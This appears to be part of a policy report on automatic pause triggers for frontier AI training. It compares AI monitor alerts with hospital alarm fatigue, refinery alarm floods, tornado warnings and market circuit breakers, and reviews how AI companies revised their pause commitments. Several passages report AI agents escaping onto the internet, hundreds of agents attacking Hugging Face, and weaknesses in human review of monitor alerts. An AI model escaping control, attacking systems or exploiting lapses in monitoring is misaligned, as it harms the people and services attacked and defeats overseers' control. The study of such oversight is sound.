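*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates an equivalent figure for AI-controlled robot arms in a simulation. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had gone too long without moving more than a centimetre. The paper works out what would happen if each alarm ended the attempt and the robot started again.

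The monitor caught 88% of failed attempts but also flagged 7.25% of successful ones. The break-even rate for such false alarms was 1.01%, so acting on the monitor's alarms was worse than ignoring them. With a second AI model controlling the arm, the monitor flagged 7.04% of successful attempts, and the break-even rate was 0.45%.

The break-even rates were so low partly because failures were fairly rare. In the first case, about 14% of attempts failed, or one for every six successes. The alarms also came late. A failed attempt ran for 220 steps, and the average alarm came at step 133, so stopping saved only 87 steps. A false alarm wasted about 14 times as much as a true alarm saved, because it required a reset and a whole new attempt. The formula therefore gives a break-even rate of 0.159 × 0.879 × 1/13.8, or about 1%. Even a monitor that caught every failure at the first step would have broken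 even at a false-positive rate of only about 3%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared several monitors, which passed 61 of 75 checks on how well or how early they detected failures, but none of the 15 checks on whether acting on their alarms cost less than never intervening. False-alarm rates were also higher than planned. One monitor with a target of flagging 5% of successful attempts flagged 26.5%.

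Acting on alarms helped in some of the tests with deliberately weakened robots, which failed more often. The benefit was largest where 34% of attempts failed. Losses were also 3 to 13 times smaller when an alarm made the arm freeze, pull back and carry on instead of starting again. Even so, on the two main robot models, the researchers could not show that any monitor was better than none.

Critics of hard triggers can cite this study as proof that an automatic response to a fairly accurate alarm may do more harm than good. Its break-even rates don't apply to frontier AI, though, because every failure in the simulation was a robot running out of time, so a miss did much less harm than a false alarm. A miss that let a model attack hospitals would probably do far more harm than a false pause. But late alarms would be a problem for AI companies too, because a pause that starts after someone has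 stolen a model prevents much less harm than one that starts before.

### Whether catastrophic stakes justify any number of false alarms

Supporters of hard triggers can argue that the exact costs hardly matter if the danger is a catastrophe. If a miss would cost $5 trillion and a false pause $50 million, pausing breaks even when only one alarm in 100,000 (0.001%) is real. Almost any alarm is more reliable than that. As the cost of a miss grows, the break-even rate approaches zero, so any number of false alarms seems acceptable.

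This argument implies an indefinite pause, which is more than most of its supporters want. In the example, a model that passes the test still has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, which is 200 times the break-even, so the company would have to pause whether or not the alarm went off. No realistic test would let it start again. Such a pause would cost far more than $50 million, because everything the technology might be worth would be lost. Some people do think companies should stop building more capable models, but they don't need an alarm to trigger a pause.

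The argument also assumes that a pause prevents all of the harm. If a pause prevents only a tenth of the harm in the $5 billion example, the break-even probability rises from 1% to about 10%. If it prevents only a fiftieth, the break-even probability is about 50%, and an alarm that is true 27% of the time no longer justifies a pause.

OpenAI's experience gives this objection some support. Less than five weeks after the company announced the security measures from its first pause, an agent got onto the internet, and Kahn concludes that those measures were insufficient. This second incident, in which one agent questioned a chatbot, was much less serious than the first, in which hundreds took part in an attack, but nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the first pause. The second pause probably prevented some harm, since OpenAI found and fixed flaws that its agents could have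 used to escape. If a company simply waits and then restarts the same training with the same safeguards, the pause only postpones the danger.

Another objection is that rivals may continue. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, the company argued that the world ends up less safe if one company stops while others race ahead. This argument is good for misuse but weak for accidents. If a company holds back a model with an ability that criminals could use to do harm, and a rival releases a model with the same ability a month later, the pause prevents at most a month of harm. But if the danger is that a company's own agents will escape during training, stopping the training prevents that harm whatever other companies do. The pauses of 2026 were mainly responses to the danger of accidents.

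Rivals don't always continue when one company pauses. Anthropic's pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's first one. But in mid-August, Anthropic was still saying its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad-hoc decisions. If all the companies paused together, none would fall behind the others. But a false alarm would cost more in total, because it would leave every company's computers idle.

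False alarms may also make people less willing to respond to later ones, and this cost rises with the stakes. Suppose each spurious pause makes a company one percentage point less likely to act on the next real danger. If a miss costs $5 billion, that lost point is worth $50 million, which doubles the cost of a false pause and raises the break-even from 1% to 2%. If a miss costs $5 trillion, the lost point is worth $50 billion, and the break-even is about 1% instead of 0.001%. With this effect, the break-even never falls much below 1%, however large the catastrophe.

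A company that was certain to respond at first would be only about half as likely to respond after 49 spurious pauses. High stakes therefore can't justify an unlimited number of false alarms if each one weakens later responses.

Pausing can still be worthwhile when many alarms are false, because an alarm that is true 27% of the time is far above a break-even rate of 1% or 2%. At the highest stakes, a company would be right to ignore such an alarm only if a single false pause lowered the chance of a response to the next real danger by about 37 percentage points. No AI company has published figures on the size of this effect. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, but it did not say whether earlier false alarms had made them sceptical.

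## Alarm fatigue in hospitals, control rooms and public warnings

Premise 4 of the argument against automatic pauses is that repeated false alarms destroy people's trust in the trigger. Hospital researchers call the wider problem alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or not at all after many alarms that needed no action. No AI company has published measurements of it, so the evidence comes from hospitals, refineries, laboratory experiments and tornado warnings.

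People can stop responding to alarms through desensitisation or because the alarms lose credibility. A nurse who has heard a monitor beep all day may no longer notice the sound, but this desensitisation takes many alarms. Another nurse may notice every beep but assume that it comes from a loose sensor, and a few false alarms may be enough to cause this loss of credibility. The difference matters to an AI company that may have to deal with thousands of monitor alerts a month but only one or two pauses a year, because pauses that rare could still lose credibility but probably wouldn't desensitise staff.

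### How many hospital alarms are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The bedside monitors, which track heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

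Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were false, compared with 87% for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a signal that looks much like ventricular tachycardia.

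A single patient produced 45% of the alarms the nurses checked. This patient's heart signal was weak in six of the seven views the monitor recorded, so the software kept missing heartbeats. Another patient, with a known, lasting rhythm disorder, set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the default settings. The average across patients is therefore a poor guide to the typical patient, and a few corrections could have removed a large share of the alarms.

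Many true alarms needed no action either. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes, in six patients, lasted the 30 seconds after which guidelines call for treatment. A nurse responding to the other 156 would have found nothing to do. Fatigue probably depends on how many alarms seem pointless to the people who answer them, and true alarms can seem pointless too. AI engineers could likewise lose patience with a trigger that correctly detects a dangerous ability if nothing visible ever follows.

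Patients can die when hospital staff ignore alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a hospital patient who died in 2010 after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal, in its 2013 warning *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*.

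The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but doesn't say how many of the 98 events it contributed to. It does give counts for other factors, including alarms that were wrongly turned off (36 events), missing or inadequate alarms (30) and alarms that staff couldn't hear everywhere they needed to (25). Hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns against using the figures to judge how common they are. The count also leaves out patients who survived because a nurse responded. It shows that a missed alarm can be fatal, but not how much false alarms add to the risk.

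### Whether false alarms slow nurses down

Measuring that effect requires comparing responses after many unneeded alarms with responses after few. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) made this comparison in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours in a children's hospital. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward needed no action.

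The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that went off when no nurse or doctor was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window. The table shows the estimated response times in minutes.

| Alarms from the same patient in the past two hours that needed no action | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
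| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

Nurses took two to three times as long to answer an alarm after 80 unneeded alarms as after a few. On the ward, the delay came from a minority of alarms that nurses left unanswered for a very long time. Nurses in the group with the most unneeded alarms answered half of their critical alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest. But they took almost an hour or longer to answer a quarter of their critical alarms, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the group with the fewest.

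Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern. A child whose monitor goes off 80 times in two hours may be sicker and need more care, and a nurse with more to do will respond more slowly even if she trusts every alarm. According to a 2020 review, *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, reacting to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time. The video study's sample was too small to separate fatigue from workload.

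Bonafide and others published a larger video study in 2017 that did adjust for such differences. It found no link between response time and the number of unneeded alarms in the previous two hours. This result is a serious problem for the simplest account of alarm fatigue, in which each unneeded alarm slows the next response.

Other factors did affect how quickly the nurses responded. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that they responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and in 10.4 minutes to other alarms, and that response times rose by 15% with every hour of the shift. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of patients per nurse also mattered. The researchers concluded that nurses use rules of thumb to guess whether an alarm is life-threatening. They also suggested that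 years of exposure to useless alarms may matter more than exposure in the past two hours, but their study couldn't test this.

Nurses who respond almost nine times as fast to the most serious type of alarm still pay attention to alarms, and seem to have learned which ones to believe. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found a similar pattern in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. The researchers estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would delay the typical confirmation by less than a second for high-severity alarms and by about 20 seconds for low-severity ones. But confirming an alarm may only mean acknowledging it on the monitor, so these times don't show how soon anyone checked the patient.

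### What worked in hospitals

Boston Medical Center greatly reduced its alarms without buying new equipment. *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, a case study by ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, describes a six-week trial on a heart ward. The hospital's data showed that most of the noise came from "warning" alarms, which sounded for minor changes in heart rate and stopped by themselves when the rate recovered. Nurses had got used to waiting for them to stop, and because nobody dealt with the cause, the same alarms kept going off.

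The hospital decided that every audible alarm should require immediate action. It turned some warnings into silent on-screen messages and raised others to the highest level, "crisis", which a nurse had to attend to every time. If a crisis alarm was pointless, the nurse had to adjust the settings to suit that patient, with a second nurse's agreement. The hospital also widened some default limits. The alarm for a slow heart rate now went off below 45 beats a minute instead of 50, and the alarm for a fast one above 130 instead of 120. Staff replaced the sensors on patients' skin every day to reduce faulty signals.

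Audible alarms fell from nearly 90,000 a week to just under 10,000. ECRI reports no harm to patients, although six weeks on one ward provides too little data to detect a small rise in rare events. Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* reports that alarms fell by a smaller proportion, from 1 million a week to 400,000, when the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units.

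The hospital made its alarms less sensitive, but it also made some of them require more of staff and gave the nurse who answered a false alarm the job of preventing the next one.

Software can also filter alarms before they reach a nurse. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) trained a model on a public collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three American hospitals. Experts had judged 71% of these alarms false. The model keeps each alarm, suppresses it or refers it for review. The researchers chose its thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the suppressed alarms would be genuine.

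On 482 test alarms, the model suppressed about 75% of the false ones (roughly 258) and 1.5% of the genuine ones (roughly two). This raised the share of genuine alarms from 28% to about 61%. A looser limit of 10% let the model suppress 87% of the false alarms, but also about 9% of the genuine ones.

Syed and Yasaei tested the model only on past recordings, and their guarantee assumes that the alarms are independent, although many come from the same recording. The guarantee also required many labelled alarms. When they set the thresholds on one part of the data and checked them on another, the best version of their method met the 5% limit in only 8 of 15 runs on the full collection. Even so, the results suggest that a hospital can remove most false alarms of this type while missing few real ones, which raising a single threshold rarely achieves.

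### Alarm floods in control rooms

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several of its processing units. Operators tried to stabilise the plant over the next five hours. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up behind it and overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. One of these pipes broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

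In the 11 minutes before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists too many alarms among the causes, along with control screens that gave no overview of the process.

Engineers call this an alarm flood, a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The usual definition is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the operators at Milford Haven faced about 25 times that rate. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial companies, and ISA-18.2, an American standard, now set targets for the industry. The table gives the main targets, as summarised in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021).

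| For each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on the work each alarm requires. Chemical Engineering's *Understand cure high alarm rates* explains that the operator has to notice the alarm, investigate it, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked. At ten minutes each, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken one operator almost 46 hours. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005), a study of 37 consoles at refineries and chemical plants, found that about a third of them met the target in normal operation.

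The Milford Haven accident provides little evidence about false alarms, so critics of automatic pauses could easily misuse it. Many of the 275 alarms were probably accurate reports of the effects of a single disturbance. Two people couldn't have read them all, even if they had trusted every one. The industry's targets therefore limit how many alarms an operator receives, whether they are true or false.

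The IChemE Safety Centre also describes a loss of trust, but links it to receiving too many alarms while the plant is running normally. The operator stops believing the alarms and gets into the habit of ignoring them. In an emergency, an overloaded operator still knows that something is wrong but gives up on the alarms and looks for the cause another way.

HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the refinery unit running when the operators should have shut it down. Supporters of hard triggers can cite this in their favour. The operators had hours of warning and the power to stop, but the alarms only informed them, and the decision remained with them while they were busy trying to save the process.

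### Experiments on crying wolf

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied loss of credibility directly in a series of experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would soon receive an electric shock, measured signs of fear such as their heart rate, and then cancelled the shock. When he repeated the threat, the volunteers showed less fear. A single false alarm could produce this effect, so it can't have been the kind of desensitisation that develops over a long shift. But Breznitz measured fear, and the volunteers could do little to protect themselves, so the experiments tell us little about whether false alarms make people less likely to act on a warning, for example by leaving a building when a fire alarm sounds.

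In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), volunteers worked on a main task while alarms went off that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when half of the alarms were true, they answered about half of them. Most of the rest answered either nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

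Matching is a poor strategy when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, though it feels reasonable. In the earlier example with 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, a company that paused for every alarm would waste about $2.5 billion. If it paused for a random 27% of alarms, to match their reliability, it would miss about 13 of the 18 dangerous models and lose about $66 billion, assuming each miss costs $5 billion.

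A hard trigger prevents this mistake because the software pauses automatically, whereas Bliss's volunteers could choose whether to respond. If people running AI companies behave like those volunteers, the experiment is evidence against letting them decide whether to pause.

These experiments also give little idea of how people respond to alarms when the danger is serious, because the volunteers heard many alarms in a short session, had another task to finish and lost very little by ignoring a true alarm. In a later experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and a slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Volunteers followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast also included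 the probability of frost.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a better model for company-wide pauses because a household may receive only a few a year and the danger is deadly. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false, close to the 73% of alarms that are false in the earlier example.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, provide the best evidence that false tornado warnings lead to more deaths. They compared tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other influences on casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the typical difference between an area and the average, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

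Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether people ignored the warnings, so something else about these areas may explain part of the difference. For instance, where tornadoes are hard to detect, forecasters may issue more false warnings and less useful true ones. The researchers controlled for how early each warning came, but not for everything that makes a warning useful.

Later researchers asked residents how they had responded to warnings, and got mixed results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. However, residents' beliefs about the number of false alarms did not match the true figures and did not predict what they did. If false alarms reduce people's response by making warnings less credible, those beliefs should predict how people respond.

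Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found no sign that false alarms made them complacent. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to do so. However, the survey relied on self-reports, and some people may have described what they thought they ought to do.

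Sheltering from a tornado takes a household perhaps half an hour, so people might tolerate more false warnings than false pauses. Hurricane evacuations are a harder test of that tolerance, because a family may lose several days and a lot of money. Dow and Cutter (1998) questioned residents of the South Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 that had prompted evacuation orders there but came ashore further north. Most residents said the first false alarm had little influence on their decision about the second storm. They looked at the forecasts and judged each storm separately.

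These studies make it likely that false alarms somewhat weaken people's response to rare public warnings, but not that they destroy it. Even Simmons and Sutter's highest estimate is a rise in casualties of about a third, so "destroy" in premise 4 is too strong for these warnings.

### Monitor alerts at AI companies

People who review alerts from AI agent monitors are in much the same position as nurses. They see many alerts, most of which need no action, and have to decide quickly. They can become desensitised, and the alerts can lose credibility with them.

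The number of alerts reviewers see depends as much on the volume of work as on the quality of the monitor. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a month and its monitor sends one session in 1,000 to a human reviewer, or about 33 alerts a day. At the industrial rate of one alert every ten minutes, one reviewer can handle 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the monitor sends one session in 100, there are 333 alerts a day, and the company needs about seven reviewer shifts a day. A company that keeps adding agents without adding reviewers will eventually have more alerts than its reviewers can handle, even if the monitor gets no worse.

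A single incident can also set off too many alerts for people to handle. A monitor that raised a separate alert for each of the hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would have overwhelmed reviewers with true alerts about one event, much as the control system did to operators at Milford Haven.

Reviewers' fatigue can undermine a trigger that looks automatic. Suppose a company has to stop all training once reviewers have confirmed ten serious alerts in a week. The pause is automatic after the tenth, but it depends on people's judgment of each alert. If tired reviewers dismiss half of the real ones, the pause will come late or not at all. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its warnings about training tasks, though fatigue may not have been the cause.

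OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This protects against fatigue when an overloaded reviewer never looks at the alert, because the activity is then supposed to stop. It gives less protection when a reviewer no longer trusts the monitor, looks at the alert for ten seconds and marks it false out of habit.

Software that filters alerts, like Syed and Yasaei's model for heart monitors, could help reviewers. Syed and Yasaei had 1,441 genuine alarms to work with, so they could measure how many their filter would silence. By contrast, as of March 2026 OpenAI had found no real cases of sabotage by its agents. A developer can stage such cases to test its filter, but it can't be sure that real sabotage would look the same.

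### Company-wide pauses

Staff are very unlikely to become desensitised to pauses of a whole company's training. The developer with twelve indicators in the earlier example averaged 1.4 false readings a year, while a nurse covering two of the beds that Drew and colleagues studied would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift. The developer would need about 130 years to produce that many false readings. Nobody would overlook a pause that also stops training across the company and costs millions of dollars a day.

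Even a few false alarms can reasonably lower an alarm's credibility. Suppose managers think an alarm has a 50% chance of being true, but their evidence is only as strong as having seen one true alarm and one false one. A first false alarm lowers their estimate to one in three, a second to one in four and a third to one in five. If their estimate rested on ten true alarms and ten false ones, three more false alarms would lower it only to 43%. A new trigger with no record therefore loses credibility most easily, so its first few alarms matter most.

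Even the less well-informed managers would have no good reason to ignore the fourth alarm, because they would still give it a 20% chance of being true, far above a break-even probability of 1% or 2%. If they matched their response to the alarm's reliability, as Bliss's volunteers did, the first false alarm would make them about 17 percentage points less likely to respond. That is a large drop, but less than half of the 37 points that would justify ignoring an alarm at the highest stakes.

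Managers may stop trusting alarms sooner than this calculation implies, because a manager whose launch is waiting has much more to gain than a nurse from deciding that an alarm is false. Many alarms about AI models also stay unresolved, as the one about Claude Opus 4 did, and people who dislike the pauses can count every unresolved alarm as a false one. But a company can investigate each pause for days or weeks, which a nurse can't do for each alarm. When an investigation confirms the danger, as it did with Astra, the trigger should become more credible. Similarly, the nurses in the 2017 study responded about twice as fast to patients whose earlier alarms had required treatment.

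A hard trigger pauses the work whether or not anyone believes the alarm. A true alarm therefore can't go unanswered because of disbelief, as it does when a nurse doubts the alarm and stays at her desk. In this respect, premise 4 is a stronger objection to pauses that depend on managers' judgement than to automatic ones.

Trust still matters when pauses are automatic, because people have to run the tests, investigate the alarm and decide when the danger has passed. Staff who assume the alarm is false may look only for mistakes that raised the score, do little to improve the safeguards and restart training as soon as the rule allows. They can also change the rule (see premise 5).

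Developers can limit the loss of credibility by saying in advance how often they expect the trigger to be wrong. If a company announces that about three in four alarms will be false and that pausing is still worthwhile, one false alarm gives people little reason to trust it less. A company that presents every alarm as proof of danger will have much more trouble explaining its first false one. In the experiment on salting roads, people followed the advice more often when they knew the odds, which suggests that stating the error rate helps.

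## Whether false alarms lead to looser triggers

According to premise 5 of the argument against automatic pauses, developers or regulators will lose patience after enough false alarms and costly pauses and will weaken the rule that triggers pauses. The weaker rule will then fail to stop real dangers.

There are three ways to respond to false alarms. One is to keep the trigger but recalibrate it, which means studying past alarms and openly adjusting the threshold or the response. Another is to disable the trigger quietly, by switching it off or narrowing it until it almost never goes off, while leaving the official rule unchanged. The third is to repeal it openly.

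Only quietly disabling or repealing a trigger supports the argument, because recalibrating one can leave people better protected than before. But a company can call any loosening a recalibration, so outsiders need to see the evidence about past alarms and check that the new trigger would still have caught the true ones.

### Alarms that people switched off

Guam's airport had a radar-based system, the minimum safe altitude warning, that alerted air traffic controllers to aircraft flying too low so that they could warn the crew. It also raised many alerts about aircraft in no danger. In March 1993, staff prepared new settings that restricted the system to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring was far from the runway and covered less than 4% of the area inside its outer edge. *GUAM ARTS-11A MSAW CHRONOLOGY* (1997), a two-page document from a later crash investigation, describes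 the change as intentional and meant to eliminate nuisance alerts.

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 descended too early on its approach to Guam and hit a hill about three miles short of the runway. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), a working warning system would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact and would probably have alerted a controller.

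The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report* that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to check it. It also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident by inhibiting the warning and managing the system poorly. FAA evaluators had noted in 1995 that the warning was inhibited, but nobody restored it before the crash.

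The Guam case is the clearest support for premise 5. False alarms led people to disable a safety system, few of those who relied on it knew it was off, and it gave no warning when the danger was real. However, its warnings only informed controllers, so it was not a hard trigger.

The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, could sound throughout the rig automatically when detectors found gas or fire. On 20 April 2010, gas from the well exploded and killed 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told the investigation by the Coast Guard and the federal offshore regulator that the alarm had been "inhibited" for about a year. The detectors still reported to the bridge, but someone there had to decide whether to sound the alarm.

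Williams testified that managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that this was accepted practice at sea and kept the general alarm from sounding whenever one of hundreds of local alarms went off over a minor problem. On the night of the accident, gas alarms went off on the bridge, but the crew there sounded the general alarm only after the first explosion.

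An earlier alarm might not have saved the people who died, because most of them were working on or near the drill floor, where the crew already knew that the well was out of control. But the case still shows the risk of replacing an automatic response with human judgement. The crew had kept the detectors and removed only their automatic link to the alarm, so the people on the bridge had to decide whether to sound it while many other alarms were going off.

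Both cases are known because people died and investigators looked into the deaths. Staff elsewhere may have disabled noisy alarms without any accident, or adjusted them sensibly, and neither would have led to a public inquiry. The two cases therefore show that false alarms can lead staff to quietly disable an alarm, but not how often this happens.

### Market halts in China and the United States

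China's stock-market circuit breaker was a hard trigger. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped share trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on its first day and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the opening. On 7 January, the index's loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening.

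Share prices rose by about 2% the next day, but by the end of January the index had lost about a fifth of its value. Removing the circuit breaker did not stop the decline, so the breaker had not been its only cause.

The index did fall by 5% and then 7%, so neither alarm was a measurement error. The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a halt locks them in, pushing the index towards the threshold. The two thresholds were also close together, and falls of 5% had been common in China the previous summer. In the United States, the first market-wide halt comes at 7%, and the market closes for the day only at 20%.

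Critics of hard triggers can fairly cite China, which repealed its rule after unwanted alarms. But the regulator abandoned the rule because the response seemed to make the danger worse, and measuring the index more accurately would not have changed that. A developer's fear of a pause doesn't raise its model's score on a hacking test. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company rushing to release a model before a test could stop it.

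American regulators reacted differently to a much larger number of halts. Under the limit up–limit down rule, exchanges stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counted 1,278 of these halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell worldwide.

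Many of the halts responded to real disorder, such as funds trading far below the value of the shares they held. But the halts also got in the way of a correction. While some shares were halted, traders found it harder to value the funds that owned them, and some halts stopped trading while a price was recovering.

The SEC and the exchanges studied that morning's trading and revised the rule over the next four years. They changed how exchanges set the middle of the band for a share that has not yet traded that day, and how trading restarts after a halt. In 2019 they also stopped doubling the width of the bands in the first 15 minutes of trading, which made the trigger more sensitive during the period when most of the trouble had occurred. The SEC made the rule permanent the same year.

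Regulators recalibrated the trigger but kept it, even after more than a thousand unwelcome activations in one day. The separate market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and regulators kept it too after a review. It had existed since 1988, so they could judge those halts against a long record. China's rule had no such record and lost credibility within four days.

### How AI companies revised their commitments

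*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with frontier AI safety policies in its December 2025 edition, and eight of them had set conditions for halting development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each revised their policies several times. OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025 and was rewriting it again in August 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version since 2023. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's 2025 revision, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Google's latest. The table lists the changes that matter most for thresholds and pauses.

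| Date | Company | Change | Reason or condition given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Signs of autonomy lead to more testing and no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | The abilities, at the level first chosen, did not need those safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May release high-risk models with safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk one | For critical risk, a rival has already released a similar model |
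| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The main threat was misuse by many people, not theft by a few employees |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its general commitment to pause | Ambiguous thresholds, political climate, safeguards too hard for one company |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds a lower level that starts an assessment, and raises its security standard | Risks can become significant before the main threshold |
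| July 2026 | Anthropic | AI-driven research gains don't count if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to mark dramatic self-improvement and was hard to define |

Anthropic's October 2024 policy change comes closest to loosening a trigger because of false alarms. Under its first policy, a model with early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic decided that such a model would not be dangerous enough to need them, so the alarm would have been false. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they might be "overly conservative" or might miss new risks.

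But Anthropic did not report that any model had set off this trigger, so it was responding to false alarms it expected rather than ones it had experienced. It also kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The change therefore resembles a recalibration more than a repeal, although Anthropic published its reasoning but no record of past alarms. It was still a loss for supporters of hard triggers, because an automatic requirement became an alert threshold.

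In the same revision, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and explained that short deadlines led to rushed work. Anthropic made this change because the old rule burdened the people who had to follow it, not because of false alarms.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision can't have followed a false alarm at the high-risk level, because the company had not yet placed any model at that level. But its models were getting close. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI had said that its deep research system, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological weapons.

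Until then, Fortune reports, OpenAI had promised not to release any model above medium risk. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI rated models after adding safeguards under the earlier framework, but under the new one it rates their abilities first and then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The exception for rivals is a clearer loosening, because it lets another company's behaviour change what OpenAI may release, even if OpenAI's own tests are perfectly accurate.

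Anthropic's revision in February 2026 is the most important case because it removed a pause commitment. The unresolved alarm over Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 probably didn't start the push for this revision. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year, so he had probably started before the alarm.

Anthropic also kept the safeguards that the alarm had triggered. Its current policy promises to maintain or improve them, and Anthropic describes their cost as reasonable. It dropped the commitment to pause at higher levels, which no model had yet triggered. If false alarms were the main reason for loosening, we would expect Anthropic to have weakened the rule that had produced a possible false alarm and kept the one that no model had triggered.

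The unresolved alarm did have some influence. Anthropic found that it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act because it was uncertain about a model. Karnofsky expected that people would mostly see a pause under such conditions as "crying wolf". His worry about how a future alarm would look is a milder version of the problem in premise 5.

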